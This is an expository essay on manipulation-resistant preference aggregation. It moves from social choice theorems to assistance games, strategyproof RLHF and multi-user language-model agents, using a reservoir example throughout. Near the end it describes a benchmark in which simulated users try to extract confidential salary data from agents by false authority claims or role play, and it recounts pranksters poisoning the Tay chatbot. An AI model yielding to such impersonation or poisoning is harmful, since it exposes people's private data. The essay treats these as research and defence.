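In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) studied random lies, in which a randomly drawn stakeholder in a random profile replaces their ranking with a random one. In the plurality audit, such a lie benefits the stakeholder about 2.5% of the time. They proved that if a rule for three plans is at least ε away from every dictatorship and from every rule with only two possible outcomes, the chance of success, summed over all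 stakeholders, is at least Cε⁶ for some constant C. If the rule treats all plans alike, the bound improves to C′ε². A randomly drawn stakeholder's chance therefore falls no faster than 1/n as the number of stakeholders n grows.

The proof resembles Gibbard's derivation from Arrow's theorem, with "never" replaced by "rarely". If random lies rarely benefit the stakeholders who tell them, then the choice between two plans rarely depends on how stakeholders rank the third. One can then turn the decision rule into a ranking rule that satisfies independence and rarely produces a cycle. A quantitative version of Arrow's theorem shows that such a ranking rule must be close to a dictatorship or almost always keep one plan at the top or bottom. The decision rule must then be close to a dictatorship or to a rule with only two outcomes.

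With more than three plans, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a similar result for rules that treat all plans alike. A fixed tie-breaking order violates that condition, as does a legal ban on one of the plans. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed it. For n stakeholders, k ≥ 3 plans and a rule at distance at least ε from every strategyproof rule, they showed that a lie pays in at least this share of profiles:

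ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ × n⁶⁷ × k¹⁶⁶).

With three stakeholders and three plans, this bound is less than 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, while the audit of plurality found 1 in 6. Mossel and Rácz say that their bound isn't tight and that they didn't try to optimize it. It matters because it shows that the share can shrink only polynomially as stakeholders and plans are added, so a designer can't make profitable lies exponentially rare. The formula isn't useful for estimating the risk in a particular case, and an operator with a short list of profiles should instead count those where a lie is profitable.

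A single voter is less likely to gain by lying in a large group. Under plurality with n voters and random rankings, the share of profiles in which any single voter can gain is at most proportional to 1/√n, because one vote matters only in a very close contest. But voters can improve their chances by coordinating. Xia (2022) proved in *The Impact of a Coalition* that for many common rules, the chance that some coalition of up to B voters can gain is proportional to B/√n until B reaches about √n, where it levels off. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) shows that when voters' rankings are independent draws from the same distribution, a coalition of a large enough multiple of √n voters can almost always elect any candidate it likes. Among a million water users, √n is 1,000, so an irrigators' association with several thousand members might be large enough to do this.

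These results also rely on votes being independent. In Xia's worst-case model, if even a small fixed fraction of votes can depart from the assumed distribution, the chance that someone can gain by lying may no longer shrink as the group grows. A single newspaper campaign might shift that many votes at once.

### Honesty on average

An operator could settle for Bayesian incentive compatibility, which only requires honesty to be best on average. Plurality voting can meet this standard. Suppose the Farms think the City and the Fishery are each equally likely to vote for any plan. An honest vote then gives the Farms an expected 6.1 points on their original scores, compared with 3.9 for a vote for the flood pulse. With these beliefs, honesty is best on average for every possible ranking, even though a lie would help in 36 profiles.

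The guarantee no longer holds once the stakeholders know one another better. Suppose the Farms are certain that the Fishery will vote for the flood pulse, and think the City will vote for either hold or the steady release. They should then lie whenever they think the City is more than 50% likely to vote for hold. Neighbours who have shared a reservoir for years will often be this sure of each other's votes.

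Average honesty also doesn't let the operator find out how strongly people feel, unless it can use payments. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2022), which is mainly about how US states and other groups cast their votes, proves this for a choice between two plans, say hold and release. Each stakeholder has a private number between −1 and 1, which is positive if the stakeholder prefers hold and further from zero the more the stakeholder cares. The paper shows that any efficient rule multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results, and chooses hold if the sum is positive and release if it is negative.

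Suppose the weights are equal and the numbers are 0.3 for the City, −0.5 for the Farms and 0.1 for the Fishery. The sum is −0.1, so the operator releases the water. If the City reports 1 instead of 0.3, the sum becomes 0.6 and the operator holds it. Whatever its true number, a stakeholder that prefers hold can only help itself by reporting 1 instead, and one that prefers release can only help itself by reporting −1. Exaggerating is therefore also best on average, unless one stakeholder has all the weight. The only rules that are both efficient and Bayesian incentive-compatible are dictatorships.

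The theorem allows stakeholders' preferences to be correlated, but it assumes that every combination of preference strengths is possible. If the operator knew that everybody cared equally, a majority vote would be efficient and give nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. The theorem also covers only a single decision without payments, so it doesn't apply to the expected-externality mechanism or to linked decisions. For more than two plans, Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a similar result by Lars Ehlers and colleagues, which requires an independence condition.

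"Efficient" here means efficient in advance, before anyone knows the strength of its own preference. A rule that misses this standard may lose little. In one of the paper's examples, any two of three states can outvote the third, and the strengths of their preferences are independent and uniformly distributed. On a scale where a coin toss is worth 0 and always getting one's way is worth 0.5, a majority vote gives each state 0.25. Deciding by the sum of the true strengths would give each 0.271. An operator that held a majority vote among three such stakeholders would lose about 8% of the possible benefit, and none of them would have any reason to lie.

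### Computing a rule for one situation

The impossibility theorems concern rules that must work for a wide range of preferences. An operator that expects only a few possible sets of preferences can use a computer to find the best rule for those, an approach called *automated mechanism design*. Conitzer and Sandholm give the computer each stakeholder's possible utilities, the probability of each, and the operator's aim. The computer then searches for the best rule under which no stakeholder gains by lying about their preferences.

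One of their examples fits the reservoir. Suppose the City has its own reserve tanks, which are equally likely to be low or full, and only the City knows which. The Fishery's preferences are known, and the Farms are not involved.

| | Hold | Steady release | Flood pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, tanks low | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| City, tanks full | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fishery | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The operator would like to hold the water when the City's tanks are low and release the flood pulse when they are full, which gives an average total of 6. But the City would then claim its tanks were low when they were full, because it prefers holding the water to the flood pulse. Without a lottery, the best rule that gives the City no reason to lie is to hold the water when the tanks are low and make the steady release when they are full, which gives an average total of 5.

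A lottery does better. If the City reports full tanks, the operator tosses a coin to choose between the steady release and the flood pulse. The City expects 1 from the toss, the same as it would get by lying, so it has no reason to lie. The total for full tanks rises from 2 to an average of 3, and the overall average rises to 5.5.

Lotteries also make the best rule easier to compute. Without them, finding it is NP-complete, even with two stakeholders and total welfare as the aim. With lotteries, the unknowns are the probabilities of each plan for each combination of reports. The honesty conditions and the aim are linear in those probabilities, so linear programming can find the best rule. With three plans and three stakeholders who each have six possible sets of utilities, there are 648 probabilities. Making honesty a dominant strategy takes 3,240 constraints, compared with 90 for making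 it best on average. The number of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of stakeholders, so the method suits small groups.

The honesty guarantee holds only for the preferences on the list. If the City's tanks are half full and it values "hold" at 5 and "steady release" at 4, preferences that are not on the list, the operator has no reason to assume that the City will report truthfully. Errors in the probabilities are less serious for a rule with dominant strategies, because they can reduce the rule's benefits but truthful reporting remains each stakeholder's best strategy. If truthful reporting is best only on average, the same errors can both reduce the benefits and give stakeholders a reason to misreport.

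Some researchers now train neural networks to find voting rules. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) combines a network that picks winners with another that models strategic voters, and trains for high welfare and resistance to lying. The method treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. Training against simulated liars tests the rule but doesn't prove that no other lie would work.

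### Whether people see that honesty is best

Even a strategyproof rule works as intended only if stakeholders recognize that honesty is in their interest. Auction experiments suggest that many don't. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder's dominant strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin reported in 1987 that their participants persistently bid more than that. When the price instead rose openly until one bidder remained, participants soon learned to drop out when it reached their own value for the item.

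The economist Shengwu Li proposed an explanation in 2017. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where a stakeholder might depart from it, the worst possible outcome of keeping to it is at least as good as the best possible outcome of departing. A procedure is *obviously strategyproof* if honesty is obviously dominant for everyone. In the rising auction, a bidder who values the item at 6 and sees a price of 3 would break even by leaving and can't do worse by staying until the price reaches 6. In the sealed-bid auction, an honest bid of 6 might win nothing, while a bid of 8 might win the item for 1. The bidder has to compare the two bids separately for each set of rival bids to see that honesty is best. In Li's experiments, participants chose their dominant strategies more often when the procedure was obviously strategyproof.

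The same idea works for some of the water-level rules. Suppose the operator wants to choose the lowest of the three ideal releases. It can open the gates gradually in front of everyone and stop as soon as any stakeholder asks. A stakeholder whose ideal is 70 gains nothing by asking at 40, because waiting can only bring the release closer to 70, and if the release reaches 70, the stakeholder can ask then and get exactly what it wants.

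The median is harder to run in an obviously strategyproof way. The operator could keep opening the gates until a second stakeholder asks it to stop. Suppose the Farms' ideal is 30. If they ask at 30, the others might wait until 100. If they keep quiet, the others might both ask at 31. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, but it isn't obviously dominant, because the worst result of asking is worse than the best result of keeping quiet. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, report that other researchers have worked out which median-type rules can run in an obviously strategyproof way, and that a large family of rules for dividing a single resource can.

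Eric Bahel and Yves Sprumont show that many rules for making decisions under uncertainty are both strategyproof and unanimous. Suppose the operator must publish two plans in April, one for a dry summer and one for a wet summer, and stakeholders may disagree about how likely each is. The operator can let the City choose the plan for a dry summer and the Farms choose the plan for a wet one. Neither can influence the other's choice, so each should name its favourite.

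But this isn't obvious in Li's sense. Suppose the City chooses first and thinks both kinds of summer are equally likely. If it honestly names hold, the Farms might name the flood pulse, and the City would expect (10 + 0)/2 = 5. If it falsely names the steady release, the Farms might name hold, and the City would expect (6 + 10)/2 = 8. If the Farms choose first, they face the same problem. Panda and Pramanik prove that with at least three plans and two possible states of the world, the only unanimous rules that are obviously strategyproof are dictatorships. An operator that divides the choice between them will therefore have to explain to the City that its report doesn't affect the plan for a wet summer.

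## When the agent learns preferences from behaviour and feedback

In the schemes so far, stakeholders tell the agent what they want by naming a plan, ranking the plans or scoring them. Many AI systems learn people's preferences less directly. A robot may watch people at work, and a company that trains a language model may ask people which of two answers they prefer. People who know that a system is learning from them can still mislead it by changing their behaviour.

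### One robot, several teachers

An *assistance game* is a model of a robot that serves a person without knowing at first what that person wants. The robot learns from what the person does, and the person has an incentive to teach it well because both want the same outcome. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to a robot that serves N people and tries to maximize the sum of their rewards. Each person would prefer that the robot maximize only their own reward, so they may benefit from misleading it about what they want.

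In the version they study most closely, each person first gives the robot a demonstration, which is a sequence of states and actions. The robot studies all the demonstrations and then acts. Let τᵢ be person i's demonstration, Rᵢ their reward function and g the function that turns the demonstrations into the robot's behaviour, possibly with some randomness. Person i chooses τᵢ to maximize the expected value of

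Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ)).

There are finitely many possible demonstrations, so g is a game form whose strategies are demonstrations, and Gibbard's 1978 theorem applies. Under a technical condition on the demonstrations people use, everyone can have a dominant strategy only if the robot follows a mixture of unilateral schemes, in which only one person's demonstration counts, and duple schemes, in which only two results are possible.

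Common learning methods aren't of this kind, and it is easy to work out how to exploit them. One widely used method describes behaviour by its features, such as how long someone spends near the river. It assumes that people usually act in their own interest but sometimes make mistakes, and it looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. Under the best-fitting reward, the robot's expected feature counts equal the average of the demonstrators' counts. A person who wants the robot's counts to be f should therefore produce a demonstration with counts as close as possible to

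N × f − (the sum of the others' counts).

The Fishery exploited the mean of the three ideal spring releases in the same way. The formula gives 3 × 70 − 50 = 160, so the Fishery's best report was 100, the highest possible. For demonstrations, a computer can quickly find the closest feasible demonstration by solving a least-squares problem.

In an earlier paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) tested such a solver in a simulated grid of 5 by 6 squares, where rewards depend on three features. Two simulated people each gave the robot one demonstration. The second person valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0, but their best demonstration depended on what the first person wanted. When the first person valued only the first feature, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person valued only the third feature, the solver's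 best path for the second differed from the one they would have chosen alone, which changed the reward the robot inferred.

### Demonstrations with consequences

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to mix racist comments into its replies. Fickinger and colleagues think this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where an offensive message has bad consequences for its author. They can't test that claim, but they analyse the general idea that people are more honest when their demonstrations affect them directly.

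Suppose each of the reservoir's stakeholders also manages a pond of its own, and the operator learns what they want by watching which plan they use there. A stakeholder now cares about

β × (the value of its plan at its own pond) + (the value of the operator's plan at the reservoir),

where β measures how much the pond matters compared with the reservoir. The operator copies the most common plan and breaks ties at random. If everyone is honest, there is a three-way tie, which is worth 5.33 to the City, as under random dictatorship. If the City uses the steady release at its pond instead of hold, the operator copies that plan, which is worth 6. The lie gains the City 0.67 at the reservoir but costs it 4β at the pond, so the City is honest if β is greater than 1/6.

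Fickinger and colleagues calculated how much this helps for three voters whose utilities for three plans add up to 1. They call a voter's utilities manipulable if the voter's best choice depends on what the others do. A three-way tie is worth 1/3 to everyone, so when β is 0, a voter may gain by lying if their second choice is worth more than 1/3. This makes one-third of all possible utilities manipulable. When β is 1, a voter whose first and second choices are worth a and b gets a + 1/3 by being honest and 2b by lying. Lying is better only if 2b is greater than a + 1/3, so only one-ninth of possible utilities are manipulable.

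Removing the incentive to mislead altogether takes much more. Suppose that each person demonstrates a single action, the robot then takes one, and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. A person who misleads the robot loses at least β on their own action and gains at most M from the robot's, so honesty is best if β is greater than M, however the robot uses the demonstrations. On the reservoir's scale from 0 to 10, each pond would have to matter more than ten times as much to its owner as the reservoir. If rewards don't have to be whole numbers, β must exceed M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best and next-best reward. A gap of 0.1 raises the threshold to 100. Stakeholders who care this much more about their own ponds than about the reservoir have little need of an operator.

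An honest demonstration also reveals only a person's favourite. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three actions. One person values the actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. They propose a second procedure, in which the robot works with each person over several rounds and lets them keep the reward only from actions they haven't already chosen. People who prefer to be rewarded sooner will choose their favourite first, then their second choice, and so on.

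An action earns 1 point from each person who ranks it first, 1/2 from each who ranks it second and 1/3 from each who ranks it third. About half the time, the robot picks an action uniformly at random. Otherwise, it draws one with probability proportional to its points. With M possible actions, the best total utility is at most a constant times √(M log M) as large as the expected total utility. At the reservoir, each plan comes first in one person's ranking, second in another's and third in another's, so each would have a 1/3 chance, as under random dictatorship.

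### Learning from comparisons

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the standard way to fit a language model to people's preferences. People called labelers compare pairs of responses, and the developer uses their answers to fit a reward model. The usual assumption is that a labeler prefers response a to response b with probability

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

where r is the reward model's score. A response with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

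Developers usually pool all the labelers' answers, which applies a voting rule they did not deliberately choose. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count. If labelers compare every pair equally often, a response's score depends on how many comparisons it wins, which is what Borda points measure. If each of the reservoir's stakeholders compares each pair of plans once and answers truthfully, every plan wins three of its six comparisons. If the Farms give one false answer, that they prefer the flood pulse to the steady release, the flood pulse wins four and gets the highest score.

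Estimating a separate reward for each labeler doesn't prevent manipulation. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, response a has 0.5 of each of two qualities, while response b has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. Labeler 1 cares only about the first quality and labeler 2 only about the second. The developer wants the response with the highest total.

| | Response a | Response b |
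|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 1, lying | 0 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if labeler 1 is honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if labeler 1 lies | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second quality as much as they like the first. This changes the choice to response b, so labeler 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. A similar lie works against a method that maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler.

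A single labeler who lies about their preferences can greatly reduce total welfare. Suppose ten labelers each value accuracy at a tenth of the maximum strength the system allows, and an eleventh values only a quality that hardly varies between responses. A useless response has a lot of a third quality, which nobody values. If the eleventh labeler claims to value that third quality at the maximum strength, this one report can outweigh the other ten. The system then picks the useless response, which is only very slightly better for the liar, and total welfare falls almost to zero.

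### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total for k labelers. Suppose each labeler's favourite response is worth 1, their second choice slightly less, and all the others almost nothing. For methods that don't use chance, the proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method either follows a dictator or can only ever choose from at most two of the responses.

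Suppose one labeler is a dictator and the others all share a favourite, which is the dictator's second choice. Suppose also that they like the dictator's favourite least. The method picks the dictator's favourite, which has a total of about 1, although the others' favourite has a total of about k. A method that always picks one of the same two responses does even worse if everyone's first and second choices are among the responses it never picks.

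The proof has a gap for methods that use chance. It covers only mixtures of dictatorships and duple schemes, but a unilateral scheme doesn't have to pick its labeler's favourite response. It could choose between the labeler's top two by coin toss, and the labeler would still do best by reporting them honestly.

This exception affects the proof's central example, in which each labeler has a different favourite but all share a second choice. A dictator would never pick the shared response, but the coin toss picks it half the time, which raises the expected total from 1 to about (k + 1)/2. The coin toss does badly if the shared response is instead everyone's third choice and is worth almost as much to them as their first two. The bound may therefore hold for all methods that use chance, but the published argument doesn't establish it.

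Even where it holds, the bound describes the worst case, and random dictatorship does far better than that at the reservoir.

### Taking the median of what labelers want

To do better than the worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the trained model can set the average level of each feature anywhere within a range, whatever it does with the others. Their algorithm, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

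1. For each labeler, find the weights that best explain their comparisons. This is the *maximum likelihood estimate*, or MLE.
2. Work out how far the true weights could plausibly be from that estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights. Repeat this for every plausible combination of weights, which gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Choose the model whose worst result over that set is best.

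If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would be a dominant strategy. Suppose three labelers give the length of an answer weights of 5, −1 and −2. The median is −1, so the trained model gives the shortest answers it can. The first labeler can't change this by reporting 500, and the other two already have what they want. But the weights sum to 2, so longer answers would have produced more welfare.

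In practice the developer has to estimate the weights from n comparisons per labeler, and an estimate on the wrong side of zero can change the outcome. This leaves a small incentive to lie. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from lying is at most a constant times

κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

Here κ is large if the labeler's comparisons reveal little about some of the features. Four times as many comparisons would roughly halve the bound.

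If everyone is honest, the loss of welfare is at most a constant times

√(d log(k/δ)/k) + k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where κ* measures how much the comparisons reveal about the best model. The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and it shrinks as more labelers join. The second comes from estimation errors, and it grows with the number of labelers. An operator that went from 10 labelers to 40 would halve the first term, but to stop the second from growing, it would need about 16 times as many comparisons from each.

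The first term is reliable only if the median and mean of the labelers' weights are close in the whole population. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 4, the mean is 1. In a large enough sample the median will almost certainly be −1, so recruiting more labelers won't lead the algorithm to the best model.

### Voting on each query

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask how to combine preferences that people have already reported, rather than how to estimate them. They study a model that repeatedly chooses between two options, picking each with some probability. As in the median method, each person's utility is a weighted sum of features.

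Suppose a program at the reservoir routinely decides whether to open a side gate and whether to clear the canal screens, and the two decisions come up equally often. The City values opening the gate at 3, while the Farms and the Fishery each value keeping it closed at 1. All three value clearing the screens at 1.

Wojtowicz and colleagues summarize the program's behaviour by its *impact*. For each decision, they subtract 1/2 from the probability of the first option and multiply the result by the difference in features between the two options, then average over all decisions. A program that always opens the gate and always clears the screens has an impact of (1/4, 1/4), because each kind of decision makes up half of the total. A stakeholder's welfare, compared with tossing a coin for every decision, is the sum of the stakeholder's weights times the corresponding components of the impact. The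 City gets 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 1, and the Farms get −1/4 + 1/4 = 0.

The possible impacts form a convex shape, here a square. Welfare is linear in the impact, so finding the program with the highest total welfare is a straightforward optimization problem. But maximizing the total gives stakeholders a reason to exaggerate. If the Farms claimed to value a closed gate at 10, the program would keep it closed.

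A vote on each decision prevents this. The program uses only each stakeholder's preferred option, and an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely to be chosen. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind is strategyproof and satisfies unanimity. Random dictatorship is one such rule, because it gives each option a probability equal to its share of the votes.

| | Chance of opening the gate | City | Farms and Fishery, each | Average |
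|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 0% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Random dictatorship | 33% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

All three rules always clear the screens.

An operator doesn't need a separate model for each stakeholder to run a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one set of parameters can reproduce its expected impact, and therefore everyone's welfare, either exactly or as closely as the operator likes. In the example, a weight of −0.69 on the gate gives a 1/3 chance of opening it. Clearing the screens with certainty would take an infinite weight, but a weight of 7 clears them 99.9% of the time. With more kinds of decision than features, the single model's choices on individual queries may differ from the random dictatorship's, but the differences cancel out in each person's total welfare.

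#### What this implies for RLHF

The same analysis shows that a model trained with pooled RLHF has the same impact as a procedure that draws a labeler at random for each query and copies their answer, provided the training queries have the same distribution as the queries the model will later face. When labelers always choose the option they prefer, and each supplies the same share of the answers on every query, this procedure is a random dictatorship and nobody gains by lying.

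The usual model assumes that labelers sometimes choose the option they like less, and do so more often when they care less. Their inconsistent answers therefore show how strongly they feel, and a labeler can gain by hiding this. Suppose the City says "open" 95% of the time, while the Farms and the Fishery each say it 27% of the time. The trained program then opens the gate in about 50% of cases. If the Farms always say "closed" instead, this falls to 41%, which they prefer. If all three always name the option they prefer, it falls to 33%, the same as under random dictatorship.

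This result is compatible with the one about the Borda count because they apply to different uses of the reward model. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a program that keeps choosing at random in proportion to the estimated preferences. If a developer instead trains the program to always pick the highest-scoring plan, there is a single winner, and the Farms can then gain from their one false answer.

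#### Where the cost is high

The 1/k guarantee for random dictatorship doesn't carry over to this setting, because welfare can be negative. If the program only decided about the gate, opening it would add 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 to the total. Random dictatorship opens it less often than a coin toss would, so a coin toss would give the stakeholders a higher expected total. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the ratio between the best total and random dictatorship's total has no upper limit. The worst cases occur when a few people care a lot about something and most others mildly prefer the opposite.

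They also estimated the loss for four sets of real choices. In the first, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second, 19 people connected with a food charity chose between possible recipients of donations. In the third, people answered trolley problems from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a vehicle should spare. In the fourth, 2,387 annotators chose between language-model answers. The researchers fitted weights to each person's choices, then compared random dictatorship with the best possible total.

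| Choices between | Average majority margin | Welfare lost | Accuracy of the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language-model answers | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Recipients of food | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Groups in trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The margin is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a choice. A margin of 0.66 means 83% agree on average, and a margin of 0.41 means about 70% do. The loss is smaller where people agree more. The last column shows how well the weights predicted choices that the researchers had held back. Random guessing would get 50%, so the weights for trolley problems are rough, and the 41.8% may partly reflect errors in them. Participants had no reason to lie in these studies, so the figures measure how much welfare a strategyproof rule loses when everyone is honest, but not how much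 the other rules would lose if people lied.

Some of the 2,387 annotators ended up worse off than with random answers, whether the model maximized total welfare, used pooled RLHF or followed the random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare and maximize the total subject to that guarantee. This amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Raising the minimum lowered average welfare, and most of that loss came from accommodating a small number of people. The method also relies on how strongly people say they feel, so it can reward exaggeration, just as maximizing the total without a minimum does.

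### Both rules need separable preferences

The median method, the vote on each query and the rules for deciding several issues at once all depend on separability. The median method works only if the developer can change one feature without limiting the others. The developer can't do this in the earlier example with two responses, because choosing b raises the first quality and removes the second.

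Suppose three labelers give the two qualities weights of (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1). The median weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so response a scores 0.5, response b scores 0.45, and the developer picks a. The first labeler prefers b, valuing it at 0.75 and a at 0.7. If they claim not to care about the second quality, its median weight falls to 0 and the developer picks b. Real answers involve similar trade-offs, such as when adding detail makes an answer longer.

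Voting on each query avoids this problem because it never has to adjust features separately, but it requires preferences to be separable across queries. This is plausible for a chatbot that answers unrelated questions from different people, but less so for a program that controls a reservoir's gates, since the Farms may want water in the morning or the afternoon but not both.

### Language models that serve several users

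Some language models already take instructions from several people at once, for example when a team shares an assistant. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on how they handle this. The interfaces had no separate role for each user, so the researchers put everyone's messages into one block of text and labelled each message with its sender. The test, called Muses-Bench, has three parts:

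- *Conflicting instructions.* A chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. The model has to decide which instructions to accept, using each user's level of authority and the organization's goals, and then carry them out.
- *Access control.* The model guards confidential information such as a salary database. It should answer an authorized human-resources director and refuse an engineer. Some users try to get around the rules by claiming false authorization or playing a role.
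- *Scheduling.* The model has to find a meeting time for several people who may not reveal all their constraints at first, so it has to ask for the missing ones.

In the first part, Yang and colleagues compare the instructions a model accepts with those it should have accepted. The score is twice the number of correctly accepted instructions, divided by the number it accepted plus the number it should have accepted. If three instructions are valid and a model accepts four, including two of the valid ones, it scores 4/7, or about 0.57.

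Yang and colleagues report that leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' instructions conflicted, and breached privacy more often as conversations went on. In the scheduling test, models were slow to notice missing information and sometimes settled on a time too early. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) reports that only GPT-5.2 protected private information completely.

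Fan and colleagues argue that a language model shouldn't be responsible for enforcing permissions. They built a system around the model that looks up what each user may see, ranks the instructions by authority and generates each user's reply separately, using only material meant for that user. A final check replaces any reply that contains forbidden text with a refusal. With four models, this system protected private information against every attack in the access-control test. It also raised the score for helping authorized users by 0.28 to 0.39 and improved accuracy in following instructions by up to 48.9 percentage points. The final check searches for listed pieces of sensitive text, so it can miss sensitive text that isn't on the list.

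Neither study measures whether users gain by misreporting their preferences. Yang and colleagues fix the users' priorities in advance and say they test compliance with explicit policies, leaving the general problem of combining preferences to future work. When authority alone settles a conflict, exaggerating a preference achieves nothing, but claiming more authority might, and the simulated attackers in the access-control test do this. An organization can check a claim of authority against its records, but it usually has no record of how much a person wants something.

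The scheduling test comes closest to the reservoir operator's problem, since each participant reports private information and the model has to find one time for everybody. But it counts a meeting as successful if the time fits the constraints the required participants stated. A participant who would rather meet after lunch can claim to be busy all morning, and if the model schedules the meeting for the afternoon, the test records a success.
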